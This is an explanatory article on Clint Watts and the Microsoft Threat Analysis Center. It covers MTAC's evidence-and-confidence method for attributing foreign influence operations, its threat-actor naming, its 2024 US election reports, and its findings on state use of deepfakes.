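# Clint Watts, the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center and the attribution of influence operations

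## Who is Clint Watts, and how did Miburo become MTAC?

Clint Watts is an American national security analyst and former FBI agent who studies how governments use the internet to sway people in other countries. In 2022 Microsoft bought Miburo, the small research firm he had founded, and built a team around it, now called the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC). MTAC's analysts investigate influence operations, mainly those of Russia, Iran and China, and Microsoft publishes their judgements about which government is behind them.

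An influence operation is an organised effort, often covert, to shape what a foreign public believes or does. Attribution is a judgement about who is responsible for an operation, stated with a degree of confidence. It is rarely certain, because the people who run these operations usually hide behind invented personas and masked internet connections, and some make their work look like another country's.

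### Influence operations and hacks

Hackers break into a computer or network to steal from it, watch it or damage it. An influence operation targets an audience and may involve no hacking. For example, according to Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022), Russian state-sponsored operations during 2021 used English-language internet reports to discourage people from taking COVID-19 vaccines, while Russian-language sites encouraged vaccination.

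Investigators of hacking depend on the technical traces an intruder leaves. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023), the white paper on MTAC's method, explains that such traces may be thin or missing in an influence case, so analysts also have to study how the accounts behave and who stands to gain.

Hacking and influence operations often support each other. In the simplest combination, hackers steal private messages and other people publish them when they will do the most damage, through a made-up persona or a friendly website. Because the messages are genuine, they are harder to dismiss than invented ones. Microsoft calls such combinations "cyber-enabled influence operations" and, on its MTAC page, gives the example of Iran, which paired targeted hacks with social media campaigns in support of Hamas after the Israel-Hamas war began in October 2023. Sometimes a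 single group does both. Microsoft's 2022 chart of Russian state hackers lists disk-erasing software, data theft and influence operations as the activities of one group, then known only as DEV-0586.

### Watts before Microsoft

Watts came to this work from counterterrorism. According to the Council of Europe's *Clint Watts* page, he was a US Army infantry officer, then an FBI special agent, then executive officer of the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the West Point military academy. He then consulted for the FBI's counterterrorism and national security branches, and supported US intelligence agencies and Special Operations Command as an analyst.

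Watts came to study Russian influence through watching extremists online. He had been tracking foreigners who travelled to join jihadist groups, and The Common Good's speaker biography, *Clint Watts*, says this let him predict in 2014 that the Islamic State would overtake al-Qaeda. From 2014 to 2016 he worked with a small team that followed the growth of Russian influence on social media. In late 2016 he and two collaborators, Andrew Weisburd and J.M. Berger, published "Trolling for Trump" in the online magazine *War on the Rocks*, drawing on some 7,000 pro-Trump accounts that they had followed for two and a half years. They described how accounts promoting Russian positions harassed critics of Russia's role in Syria and spread false stories about Hillary Clinton's health.

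That article made Watts a public figure. He testified on Russian interference before the Senate Intelligence Committee in March 2017, became a contributor to NBC News and MSNBC, and fronted Hamilton 68, a dashboard of supposedly Russia-linked Twitter accounts. Most of the accounts it tracked belonged to ordinary people, according to Racket News' *CTI Files #4*. In 2018 he published *Messing with the Enemy*, a book about surviving hackers, terrorists, Russians and fake news on social media.

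By the time Microsoft hired him, Watts's views on Russia were well known, and he often stated them on television. He had also spent several years following the same foreign accounts daily and noticing when their behavior changed, which few people had done for long.

### Advanced persistent manipulators

Watts's main theoretical contribution is the term "advanced persistent manipulator" (APM). He adapted it from "advanced persistent threat" (APT), which security researchers use for a well-funded hacking group that gets into a network and stays there unnoticed for long periods. Watts proposed that social media companies faced an equivalent. *Advanced Persistent Manipulators (APM)* (Watts, 2019) gives a one-page definition of an APM as an actor, or several acting together, who carries out an "extended, sophisticated, multi-platform, multi-media information attack" on a chosen target.

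Under this definition, an APM keeps going after a platform closes its accounts, works across all the major platforms at once, and can afford good staff and technology. It studies user data to learn about its audience. It also knows the platforms' terms of service and follows them where it can, relying on protections for free speech. That last trait begins to weaken the comparison with hacking, because breaking into a network is plainly forbidden, while an APM may be posting legal opinions on a site that permits them. "Speech is far tougher to police than a breach," Watts wrote in a longer essay for the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a programme of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank.

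In that essay Watts also set out a way of working. Since accounts are anonymous, he suggested that investigators reason backwards:

1. What is the manipulation meant to achieve? Aims range from discrediting one person, which is cheap, up to spreading fear or distorting a whole audience's sense of what is real.
2. How is it being done? A forged document costs little. A troll farm costs more, and a sham think tank with credentialed academics more still.
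3. Which actors want that result and can afford those means?

His example was Russia. He argued that in 2014 Russian propagandists set out to persuade Western audiences that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, was the best defence against terrorists, and soon also tried to discredit individuals who disagreed. Later they used social media to arrange in-person gatherings in the United States, including opposing pro- and anti-Muslim rallies in Texas. He thought companies were missing this offline activity because they looked only at what happened on their own sites.

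The method's third step is weak because several governments may want the same outcome and have the money for it, and a clever one can imitate another. Microsoft concedes both points in the 2023 white paper. Motive and means can narrow a list of suspects, but rarely to one, and an analyst who starts with a favourite suspect will find that the motive fits.

Watts also defined the category very broadly. His spectrum of manipulators included activists, extremists, political campaigns, lobbyists, public relations firms and very rich individuals, and he expected the best-resourced of these to outdo many states. Under his definition, a manipulator need not be foreign. MTAC has applied the idea more narrowly, to governments and those who work for them, so Microsoft doesn't have to judge American campaigns and lobbyists. Watts's prediction in the essay that some states would hire outside firms to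 do their manipulating has held up. Microsoft's *5 things you need to know about tracking today’s nation-state threats* (2025) reports that many of the most persistent actors MTAC follows are private businesses working for governments, and that they are often better at the job than the in-house teams they replaced.

Microsoft adopted the essay's label. *Defending Ukraine* referred to Russian "APM teams" a week after Microsoft announced the purchase of Miburo, and the 2023 white paper links to the essay. Watts also claimed that investigators would identify manipulators by their sustained, coordinated behaviour and could not do so from technical signatures alone. That claim is more important than the label, and MTAC still works from it.

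### Miburo

Watts founded Miburo Solutions in 2012, according to the trade magazine CRN, though other accounts give January 2013. The firm was based in Cold Spring, a village in New York State. CRN's *Microsoft Acquires Firm That Specializes In Identifying Foreign Cyber Threats* calls it "small" but gives no headcount. Miburo's website described the firm as a team of researchers and consultants who helped to defend democracies and their citizens from extremism and authoritarian influence. The Milken Institute's *Clint Watts*, a later biography, calls it a "digital analysis and consulting company". Neither description names a client, so it's hard to tell who paid for the work or how much of it was consulting rather than published research.

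Miburo's staff could read the languages that the propaganda was written in, and its teams traced campaigns in 16 of them. These skills proved valuable in its best-known investigation, which concerned China. *The One Like One Share Initiative* described a network of nearly 100 social media influencers with ties to Chinese state media. They posted in at least two dozen languages, among them Arabic, Hausa and Spanish, to a combined following of more than 11 million. The pattern was visible only when the accounts were compared, because many of the influencers came across as ordinary lifestyle or travel personalities, and a viewer who followed only one of them, in one language, would have had little reason to suspect a programme.

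The Associated Press drew on Miburo's research for a story that the Taipei Times (2022) carried on 1 April 2022. By then the count had reached at least 200 influencers in 38 languages. The larger number may reflect further research or a looser test, since it covered anyone with "connections" to the Chinese government or its state media, which can range from a salary to a sponsored trip. Watts told the reporters that the strategy relied on repetition: "It is just about volume, ultimately." Neither count measures how many viewers the influencers persuaded. The audience of 11 million followers is also a sum across accounts, so it may count the same person more than once.

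### The sale and the war in Ukraine

On 14 June 2022 Microsoft announced that it had agreed to buy Miburo, and it completed the purchase on 1 July for an undisclosed price. Tom Burt, the corporate vice president who wrote the announcement, said the new analysts would help Microsoft detect new attacks and "shed light on" how foreign actors use information operations together with hacking. Microsoft already had a large operation for finding hackers, and it was buying Miburo for analysts who could explain what the hackers' employers were trying to make the public believe.

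Burt named no country. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave the context eight days later in his foreword to *Defending Ukraine*, a report on the first four months of Russia's full-scale invasion. Smith divided Russia's online effort into three parts. Hackers had launched waves of destructive attacks on 48 Ukrainian agencies and enterprises. Others had tried to penetrate 128 organisations in 42 countries outside Ukraine, mostly to spy on them. Influence teams were targeting four audiences. They wanted Russians to keep supporting the war and Ukrainians to lose faith in their country's ability to resist. In America and Europe they aimed to split the allies and deflect talk of war crimes, and they had begun to court countries that had not taken a side.

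Smith argued that the influence teams had copied a technique from the hackers, who may plant malicious code in a network and leave it there until it is needed. He wrote that Russian teams similarly place a false story online in advance, then have many government-run and government-influenced websites "report" it at the same moment, and finally push those reports through social media. His examples included the story that Ukraine hosted sinister biological laboratories. Smith concluded that defenders should stop studying the three kinds of operation in separate departments, because one government was running them all together. He complained that many Russian influence campaigns ran for months before anyone properly detected or reported them, and he presented the Miburo purchase as part of the remedy.

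The numbers in the foreword suggest why Microsoft felt it needed help. It could count the victims of hacking, but for influence it offered an estimate that Russian operations had increased the spread of Russian propaganda by 216 percent in Ukraine and 82 percent in the United States after the war began. That estimate measures how far the material spread, not whether it changed anyone's mind. The rise would also look dramatic in any country that had paid little attention to Russian outlets before the invasion.

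By June 2022 Microsoft had committed $239 million in financial and technology assistance to Ukraine and had helped its government move its data out of the country and into the cloud. This work gave Microsoft's staff an unusually close view of Russian hacking. It also meant that the new team would be naming Russia as a culprit while working for a company that had openly taken Ukraine's side.

### The team inside Microsoft

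Miburo's staff joined Customer Security and Trust, a part of Microsoft that deals with law and public policy as well as security. Mike Yeh, who signs for the unit in Microsoft's (2026) *Digital Defense Report*, is also a deputy general counsel. MTAC's page lists related initiatives including the Digital Crimes Unit, which has worked against cybercrime since 2008, and a cybersecurity diplomacy team. MTAC is therefore organizationally close to the people who present Microsoft's positions to courts and governments.

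MTAC works most closely with the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Center (MSTIC), a separate team that tracks hacking groups through the technical signals of their intrusions. MTAC's analysts follow influence campaigns, and when a campaign involves a hack, they start from MSTIC's findings and add political context, such as why a government would want certain documents made public in a particular week. The division isn't strict. Microsoft's list of *Digital Threat Analysis Center (DTAC) posts* includes one on an ordinary hacking case, that of SEABORGIUM, a group MSTIC had caught stealing passwords through persistent phishing.

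The backgrounds of MTAC's staff look similar to those of Miburo's. Microsoft wrote in 2025 that MTAC's staff come from universities, journalism, think tanks and government, and that each speaks at least one language besides English. The team covered at least 16 languages, the same figure Microsoft gave for Miburo three years earlier.

The team was first called the Digital Threat Analysis Center, or DTAC. Watts still used that name in December 2022, when the South China Morning Post's *Russia is boosting its cyberattacks on Ukraine and its allies, Microsoft says* gave his title as general manager of the digital threat analysis centre. The white paper of 31 January 2023 has MTAC in its page headers but DTAC throughout its text. The new name was in ordinary use by 6 September 2023, when OnMSFT's *Russia uses internet to stir global political instability, Microsoft claims* (2023) quoted Microsoft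 introducing a report from "the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center". The switch probably came during the first eight months of 2023. Old bylines on Microsoft's public policy blog, On the Issues, are not reliable evidence of the date because the company has since relabelled them, and the post of December 2022 now carries the MTAC name.

Watts is the last known head of MTAC and probably still its head at the end of 2026. The Council of Europe's biography, which was still online in June 2026, lists him as general manager, but it is undated and could be years old. Microsoft's own page for the team named no leader in March 2026. The last post that Microsoft lists under Watts's name on its policy blog dates from 23 October 2024, two weeks before that year's US presidential election. Until then, he had signed a post every month or two. No newer public statement confirming him as head or naming a successor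 has come to light.

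## How does MTAC decide who is behind an operation, and what do its names mean?

### What analysts watch

MTAC's analysts look for signs that seemingly unconnected accounts or websites are coordinated. Typical signs are identical wording, posts that appear within minutes of each other, and a local news site that is only a few days old.

The order of events can also reveal an operation. In *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*, a joint study by NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (NATO StratCom) and a Ukrainian counterpart, Smith, Pamment and colleagues (2026) followed a false story about Georgian and Ukrainian soldiers attacking each other. At least 17 Kremlin-linked outlets ran it. The news agency RIA Novosti credited the Telegram channel of Andrey Marochko, a known propagandist, but another agency, TASS, had published the story before Marochko posted it,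 so his channel was probably not the real source.

MTAC also tracks actors it already knows. In September 2024 the US government seized web domains from a Russian operation that Microsoft calls Ruza Flood and others call Doppelganger. Within days the operation was moving its sites to new addresses, according to Microsoft's *Russia leverages cyber proxies and Volga Flood assets in expansive influence efforts* (2024). An analyst who knows the old sites can recognise the new ones, so the second attribution is much easier than the first.

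When an operation includes a hack, MTAC can also use MSTIC's findings. In a post on how it tracks hacking groups, Microsoft (2023) mentions their malware, the servers they control it from and the victims they choose. A match with a known group gives MTAC a suspect with a history instead of an anonymous persona on a hackers' forum.

### The six cells

In 2022 investigators still had no common standard for deciding when such clues justified an accusation. The Carnegie Endowment (2022), an American think tank, reported on a workshop that June for about thirty leading figures from research groups, social media companies and government agencies. The participants agreed on which kinds of evidence are most conclusive but disagreed about how to judge ambiguous cases and when to publicise them.

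MTAC set out its own standard in the white paper of 31 January 2023. Analysts first sort the evidence by kind and by source, then weigh all of it together, and finally state a judgement with a confidence level. The sorting uses a table of six cells. This version gives one of Microsoft's examples for each:

| | Technical evidence | Behavioural evidence | Contextual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open source** | Who registered a website's domain | Which accounts repost and follow each other | Who would benefit from the story |
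| **Proprietary source** | The email address behind an account | Activity inside a private group | Patterns from a platform's earlier attributions |

Microsoft expected to base most attributions on open sources alone and to add its own telemetry only sometimes. This is probably because the examples in the bottom row are data that a social network holds about its users, and many of the operations MTAC follows run on networks Microsoft doesn't own, such as X and Telegram.

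The table is a shortened version of one in Pamment and Smith's *Attributing Information Influence Operations* (2022). The original also has a third row for classified sources, such as intercepted communications and informants, and a fourth column for legal and ethical questions, including whether it is proportionate to blame anyone publicly.

Microsoft dropped both without giving a reason. Leaving out classified sources limits the method to evidence that a company can collect for itself. But MTAC also cites published findings by the FBI and the US Justice Department, which may rest on secret intelligence.

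The column missing from MTAC's table is the bigger loss. Pamment and Smith use it to record a company's political and commercial interests, among other things. They point out that a company may hesitate to name a government that could shut it out of a market or retaliate with new regulations.

### Confidence and probability

The white paper has three confidence levels, which Microsoft took from a US intelligence estimate of 2007 on Iran's nuclear programme:

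- **High:** the information is of high quality, or the question allows a solid judgement. The judgement may still be wrong.
- **Moderate:** the information is credible and plausible, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher rating.
- **Low:** the information is questionable or fragmentary, or there are serious doubts about the sources.

These confidence levels describe the evidence behind a judgement, not the probability that it is true. An analyst who has tossed a coin thousands of times and found it fair can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50 percent. A colleague who has only heard a rumour that the coin is weighted towards heads might say that heads is likely, but with low confidence. In an attribution, "Iran probably did it" states a likelihood, and "moderate confidence" describes the evidence for it.

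ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, tells analysts in its directive *ICD 203* to explain the likelihood of an event separately from their confidence in the basis for the judgement. It prescribes fixed sets of terms for likelihood, one of which runs from "almost no chance" through "roughly even chance" to "almost certain". Microsoft's white paper also calls for words such as "probably" and "likely" but sets no scale, so two MTAC analysts could mean different things by them.

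Even professionals have trouble keeping likelihood and confidence separate. According to the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence officers, senior readers were confused when an assessment put both in the same sentence. Smith and colleagues also confuse the two. They say MTAC uses five levels tied to number ranges, whereas the white paper has three levels and no numbers. They also rate one of their own findings "high (>80% likelihood)", although their comparison table labels anything from 80 upwards "very high".

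### The Charlie Hebdo attribution

MTAC used the method publicly three days after the white paper's date. On 3 February 2023, Microsoft's *Iran responsible for Charlie Hebdo attacks* (2023) blamed an Iranian state group for an attack on the French satirical magazine. Microsoft's *Digital Threat Analysis Center* page credits the post to Watts.

In December 2022 Charlie Hebdo announced a competition for cartoons ridiculing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In early January an unknown group calling itself Holy Souls claimed to have stolen the personal details of more than 200,000 of the magazine's customers. It released a sample with names, phone numbers and home addresses, and offered the rest for 20 bitcoin, then about $340,000. Le Monde confirmed with several victims that the sample was genuine. Dozens of fake French accounts then promoted the leak on social media.

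Microsoft identified Holy Souls as NEPTUNIUM, a group that the US Justice Department calls Emennet Pasargad. The evidence that it published fits into the six cells like this:

| Cell | What Microsoft published | Can a reader check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source technical | No domains, IP addresses or company records | No |
| Open-source behavioural | Fake accounts, many of them new, posted identical screenshots of a defaced website before the press had covered the hack in any depth. Two more accounts impersonated a technology executive and a Charlie Hebdo editor | Partly; Twitter suspended the two impersonators |
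| Open-source contextual | The cartoon contest, threats from Iranian officials, mistakes in French, and a resemblance to methods that the FBI had described | Mostly |
| Proprietary technical | Nothing | No |
| Proprietary behavioural | Nothing | No |
| Proprietary contextual | A statement that MTAC had seen the same tactics in earlier Iranian operations | Only where those operations are public |

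The case for an Iranian connection is good. The fake accounts started criticising the cartoons on 4 January, the day Iran's foreign minister promised a response to them. The accounts had the screenshot so early that whoever ran them was probably in touch with the hackers.

But nothing in the table points specifically to NEPTUNIUM. Another Iranian group with the same grievance could have left the same public traces. Microsoft acknowledges that the attribution rests on "a larger set of intelligence", which presumably includes the evidence for NEPTUNIUM, but readers can't check it.

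The post also gives no confidence level, although the white paper calls for one. Leaving it out was common at the time. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 reports on influence operations and found that eight expressed high confidence, two medium and none low. Most of the others presented their attributions as fact.

### False flags, shared motives and hired firms

The evidence that readers can check is also the easiest for another country to imitate in a false-flag operation. In October 2022 the FBI sent companies a notice describing how Iranian groups combine hacks, leaks and invented personas, so by January an imitator could have copied those methods from the notice. Many hackers also do some of the things that Microsoft lists as resemblances, such as using a persona to claim credit and contact journalists. Nothing suggests that anyone framed Iran in this case. Still, login records would be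 harder to fake than a style of posting, and MTAC was expected to make most of its attributions without them.

A more common problem is that different kinds of groups can share a motive. Holy Souls put a price on the data, as a criminal gang would. The fake accounts and the timing make a purely criminal explanation unlikely, but the motive alone couldn't have ruled it out. MTAC's reasoning seems weaker when it tries to establish who gave the orders. In 2024 it inferred that the top of the Kremlin was directing several Russian groups because they had begun targeting Kamala Harris at about the same time. Groups that followed American news would probably have done that anyway once she became the Democratic nominee.

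Hired firms separate the people who run an operation from whoever wants it done. Pamment and Smith examined a database of operations that social media companies had removed. Public relations, marketing and strategic communication companies accounted for about 21 percent of the attributed cases, the largest single category, and governments for 7 percent. A platform's records may show that such a firm ran the accounts, but they rarely show who the client was. To identify the client, investigators need evidence from payments, contracts or private messages.

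The link between Ruza Flood and ANO Dialog, a Russian state organisation, is better supported. According to Microsoft, Dialog employees created two of the operation's propaganda outlets within two weeks of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. MTAC judged that the teams who later ran them "almost certainly" worked at Dialog's direction. In September 2024 the US Justice Department also tied the operation to Dialog and to Russia's Presidential Administration.

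Smith and colleagues recommend that investigators state how far a government was involved, because phrases like "Kremlin-backed" can mean almost anything. They adapt a ten-stage scale that Jason Healey, an American cyber policy scholar, devised for hacking. In a "state-encouraged" operation, the government approves of the operation but does not run it. In a "state-coordinated" one, it gives practical help, often in secret. In a "state-ordered" one, it uses an outside group to do the work. Claims of greater government involvement tend to depend more on private evidence.

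### The NATO StratCom test

Smith and colleagues did their study mainly to try the full twelve-cell framework on Russian operations concerning Ukraine. They worked mostly from open sources, as MTAC usually does, so their results are also relevant to MTAC's method.

Technical clues were often weak on their own. One example is fondfbr.ru, a website that spread a false story about Ukraine deporting children to Spain. A "private person" had registered it through a large Russian registrar, it shared a server address with about 1,700 other sites, and it used free security certificates. Many harmless websites fit that description. The site was suspicious because of its public association with Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of a well-known Russian troll farm.

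The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, had much better technical evidence in a case it investigated. After the European Union banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, the institute's analysts looked for replacement sites. They counted a site only if it matched on at least two technical indicators, such as the same server address and the same Google Analytics account, which is unlikely to happen by coincidence.

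From these and other cases, Smith and colleagues concluded that a robust attribution needs independent indicators from at least two categories of evidence, a stated confidence range, and an account of what is missing. The Charlie Hebdo post offers evidence from two categories, behavioural and contextual, but gives no confidence range.

The study's fullest example was a campaign about corruption in Ukraine. Analysts collected more than 130,000 messages from July to December 2023 and picked out 86 clusters that pushed a common theme. Several Telegram channels posted identical material within one to three minutes of each other. Eleven accounts left 19 nearly identical comments under posts by Ukrainian media, and the comments matched templates from a channel called Digital Army of Russia. The analysts judged with high confidence that the Russian state had shaped or coordinated the campaign, though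 they found no contracts or payments.

Part of that argument is circular. The analysts had classed the clusters as pro-Kremlin partly because the messages matched Kremlin propaganda, and then counted the match as evidence of Russian responsibility. The synchronised posts and copied templates don't have this problem, so they should be treated as stronger evidence.

The study couldn't measure how often the framework leads to the wrong country, because it included only cases that already looked Russian, and none was a known false flag. Pamment and Smith also co-wrote the study, so they were testing their own framework.

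### Floods and Storms

Microsoft used to name state hacking groups after chemical elements, such as NEPTUNIUM. In April 2023 it switched to weather-themed names. The second word of a state group's name now indicates its country (Blizzard for Russia, Typhoon for China, Sandstorm for Iran), and the first word only distinguishes it from that country's other groups. NEPTUNIUM is now Cotton Sandstorm.

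Microsoft's naming scheme began with eight families, each standing for a country. By April 2026 it had 23, including Tornado for the United States, although Microsoft's public list contained no group with Tornado in its name.

Microsoft uses the name Flood for influence actors from any country, so readers have to check its list to see that Taizi Flood is Chinese and Sefid Flood is Iranian. The four Russian actors (Volga, Neva, Oka and Ruza) do share their names with Russian rivers. Some groups that run influence operations have other names. Cotton Sandstorm, for example, ran a campaign against Charlie Hebdo but kept the type of name Microsoft gives hacking groups.

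A Storm number is a temporary label for activity that seems related but that analysts can't yet attribute. They may later merge the cluster into a known group or combine it with other clusters to form a new one. Microsoft requires high confidence about the actor's origin or identity before giving it a full name. It also aims to know the actor's infrastructure, tools, victims and motives. If Microsoft never reaches that confidence, the number can stay indefinitely.

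Volga Flood went through this process. It started as Storm-1841, Microsoft's label for Rybar, which presents itself as a grassroots Russian military blogger. By September 2024 Microsoft was using the new name and could describe the organisation in some detail. The group's leaders had worked for Russia's defence ministry and for Prigozhin's media group. MTAC also assessed that some of Rybar's resources came from the Presidential Administration, but the report doesn't show the evidence for this. Storm-1516, another Russian influence actor, has since become Neva Flood, though the April 2026 list still had a separate entry under the old number.

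A Storm number alone doesn't imply that a government is involved. Microsoft lists Storm-2657, also known as Payroll Pirates, as American and financially motivated. In September 2026 Microsoft published *Storm-3168: Agentic-driven cloud attacks using compromised service principals*, which names no country in its title. It describes attacks that used AI agents and hijacked the accounts that software uses to log in to cloud services.

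Some clusters with Storm numbers are state-backed. Storm-2035 appears on the list as an Iranian influence actor. In July 2026 Microsoft described how Storm-2945 had broken into hotel Wi-Fi networks to steal data from business travellers. The Insider's *Hackers linked to Russia’s Foreign Intelligence Service intercepted hotel Wi-Fi worldwide* (2026) reported that this cluster is linked to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state group. Microsoft can evidently be sure of a cluster's country before it is ready to name it.

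### Matching names across companies

Other security companies have their own names for the same groups. Midnight Blizzard, for example, is also called Cozy Bear and APT29. In 2025 Microsoft and its competitor CrowdStrike began publishing a shared list of equivalent names, which CrowdStrike said would help defenders connect reports from different sources, according to ITPro's *Confused at all the threat group names?*. Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* said that Google's Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 would also contribute.

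Such a list works well only when two companies define a group the same way, and often they don't. Microsoft lists CrowdStrike's name Imperial Kitten as an equivalent for three separate Iranian groups: Crimson, Cuboid and Smoke Sandstorm. A defender who reads a report on Imperial Kitten can't tell from the list which of the three it concerns.

The list is also less complete for influence actors than for hackers. It gives Dragonbridge and Spamouflage as other researchers' names for Taizi Flood. But in April 2026 it gave no other name for Ruza Flood, even though MTAC had identified that group as Doppelganger in 2024.

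## How do MTAC's findings reach the public, and what have they said about AI?

### The post, the PDF and the press

During the 2024 US election campaign, Microsoft usually announced MTAC's findings in a short On the Issues post and published a longer PDF report with it. Journalists reported the findings within a day or so. Microsoft also sent private warnings to people whom hackers had targeted.

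The posts were for general readers. In Microsoft's *Iran Targeting 2024 US Election* (2024), Watts described four Iranian groups without naming any of them and gave very little of the evidence against them. Microsoft's nine-page PDF, *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (2024), names the groups and includes screenshots, footnotes and an appendix on what six Iranian groups had done in earlier elections.

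Readers can check more of the PDF's claims about some kinds of operation than about others. Microsoft named three of the four fake American news sites that one Iranian network ran, linked to an archived article and cited earlier research by another security company. For the hacking cases, it named the groups it held responsible but did not publish the web addresses they had used or its reasons for blaming them.

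Microsoft's posts omit some of the caveats in its PDFs. In October 2024 a video smearing Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, spread on X. Microsoft's *Lead-up to Election Day 2024* (2024), the PDF for that month, attributes the video with moderate confidence to a Russian group and notes that researchers disagreed about how much it had been doctored. The accompanying post (Microsoft, 2024) left out the confidence level and the disagreement, and changed "nearly 5 million views" to "more than 5 million". The post also seems to count a video accusing Kamala Harris of poaching in Zambia among Russia's AI-enhanced deepfakes, although the PDF describes it as a staged interview with someone posing as a park ranger.

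The news release for the October report included a stronger claim. ABC News' *Efforts by Russia, Iran and China to sway US voters may escalate* quoted Watts's statement that foreign actors' ability to spread deceptive content quickly "can significantly impact public perception and electoral outcomes". Nearly the same sentence appears in the post but not in the PDF, which contains no evidence that any operation changed a result.

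Almost no information about Microsoft's private warnings is public. In August 2024 Watts wrote only that Microsoft had "since notified those targeted", without saying when. On MTAC's page, Microsoft says the team shares intelligence with democratic governments, but not which ones or what it tells them.

### The five election reports

Microsoft published five reports on foreign interference in the 2024 election. Watts's author archive includes the posts for the last three.

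- **November 2023:** Microsoft used earlier elections to anticipate the next one. It recalled that Iran had impersonated American extremists in 2020, and had since combined cyberattacks with influence operations in Bahrain and Israel.
- **April 2024:** Interference had started more slowly than in 2016 and 2020, because the primaries were less contested. Microsoft's *Russian US election interference targets support for Ukraine after slow start* counted at least 70 Russian actors spreading disinformation about Ukraine. China was trying to widen social divisions, and Iran had done little so far.
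- **August 2024:** Iran had become active, with fake news sites aimed at both left and right and attempts to hack people in politics.
- **September 2024:** Russian groups had turned on Harris after she entered the race. Fortune (2024) described two of their fake videos. One showed her supporters supposedly attacking people at a Trump rally, and the other, which went viral, blamed her for a hit-and-run in 2011.
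- **October 2024:** All three countries were active. Chinese accounts were attacking Republicans in Congress who had criticised Beijing, though one such campaign, against Senator Marsha Blackburn, got almost no response from real users. Cotton Sandstorm, the Iranian group that MTAC had blamed for the Charlie Hebdo attack, had probed election websites in swing states that April. MTAC expected it to launch an operation soon.

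The government backed up some of these findings. ODNI confirmed within a week that Russians had staged the hit-and-run video, and the State Department later named Telegram and X accounts that MTAC had exposed in August.

### The Iranian phishing email

In the best-known finding from the five reports, Microsoft said that hackers took over a former senior adviser's account in June 2024 and used it to email a high-ranking official on a presidential campaign. They made the message look like a forwarded email and included a link that passed through a domain they controlled. Microsoft blamed Mint Sandstorm, a group run by the intelligence unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). On 13 June, a few days before the email, the same group had tried and failed to log in to a former presidential candidate's account.

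Microsoft didn't name the campaign or the people involved. It also didn't say whether the phishing had worked, as The Record's *Iranian hackers ramping up US election interference, Microsoft warns* pointed out. Microsoft was unsure of the motive for the failed login, because Mint Sandstorm regularly spies on senior politicians for reasons unrelated to elections. Axios' *Iranian hackers target U.S. presidential campaign official, Microsoft says* (2024) reported that uncertainty, but Watts's post didn't mention it.

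Donald Trump's campaign then announced that it had been hacked, and cited Microsoft's report in suggesting that Iran was responsible. Some news outlets treated the announcement and the report as one story. TechRadar's *Trump 2024 campaign allegedly targeted by Iranian hackers* (2024) credited Microsoft with revealing an attack on Trump's campaign. Another article, *Microsoft confirms Iranian groups are attempting to influence the US election*, said that the hackers had emailed a former senior adviser of the Trump campaign. Microsoft had said that the email came from the adviser's account, and had not said whom the adviser had worked for.

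Readers could reasonably guess that Microsoft meant Trump's campaign, but they couldn't confirm it from the report alone. The same hackers were targeting both sides. CYFIRMA's *IRAN STEPS UP EFFORTS IN U.S. ELECTION MEDDLING* describes attempts in May and June on the personal email accounts of about a dozen people connected to Trump or Joe Biden. Iran's mission to the United Nations told Reuters that Iran does not interfere in American elections, teiss reported.

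On 19 August, ten days after Microsoft's report, ODNI, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint statement attributing the hack of Trump's campaign to Iran, according to Defense One's *Iran hacked Trump campaign, US agencies conclude* (2024). A month later, the three agencies added that the hackers had emailed an excerpt from the stolen material to people then working with Biden's campaign (ODNI, 2024). The agencies had no information that any of the recipients had replied.

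On 27 September the Justice Department announced charges against three IRGC employees. Prosecutors said the men began trying to hack Donald Trump's campaign in May and broke into the email accounts of campaign officials and other Trump allies, according to ABC News' *Iranian operatives charged in the US with hacking Donald Trump's presidential campaign*.

The government's account supports Microsoft's main claim that IRGC hackers were targeting a presidential campaign, but it doesn't show that they got in through the June email. The Hacker News' *Election Interference and Cybercrimes* (2024) dates their access to campaign documents to around May, before that email. Perhaps the hackers were already inside and wanted more accounts, and had taken over the adviser's account earlier.

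In its October report, Microsoft summarised the indictment but did not say whether the June email was part of the same case. It added that Mint Sandstorm had since broken into an account of a "notable Republican politician", after targeting another of the person's accounts in June. The politician was probably the former candidate. Microsoft said it had warned the person both times.

### Deepfakes in 2024

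Many people expected AI to make the 2024 election much easier to manipulate. In April, Microsoft reported that realistic deepfake videos of leaders and candidates had not yet caused mass deception. Audiences were more likely to share simple forgeries, such as a false story with a real news agency's logo on it. When AI did fool people, MTAC saw several patterns:

- Real material altered with AI was more influential than material made entirely by AI.
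- Fake audio worked better than fake video.
- A fake phone call or other private moment worked better than a fake public speech.
- People were easier to fool during a crisis or breaking news.
- Little-known people were easier to impersonate than world leaders.

Microsoft also warned that this could change quickly. It wrote that any sophisticated deepfake released to influence the November vote would probably be made with a tool that was not yet on sale.

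Watts was more confident that September, when he spoke at the Billington Cybersecurity Summit in Washington. Over 14 months, his team had logged hundreds of cases of governments using AI online. Breaking Defense's *Deepfakes deepfail* reported him saying that all the Russian actors the team followed had tried deepfakes and gone back to "small video manipulations". He thought the most overlooked use of language models was writing more text in foreign languages. China used AI more heavily than Russia did, partly, he thought, because it had fewer operatives who knew Western culture.

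Watts also said that audiences had been "remarkably brilliant about detecting deepfakes in crowds". On social media, many people know how a famous politician looks and talks, so somebody usually notices when a video is fake. According to The Washington Times (2024), he added that people tend to be duped when they are alone. That would help explain why a faked phone call can be more convincing than a faked speech.

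Watts had seen a lot of fakes, and his impressions are plausible, but he drew them from cases his team had already identified as AI. A deepfake that fooled everyone, including MTAC, wouldn't have been in the log, so the log probably makes audiences look better at spotting fakes than they are.

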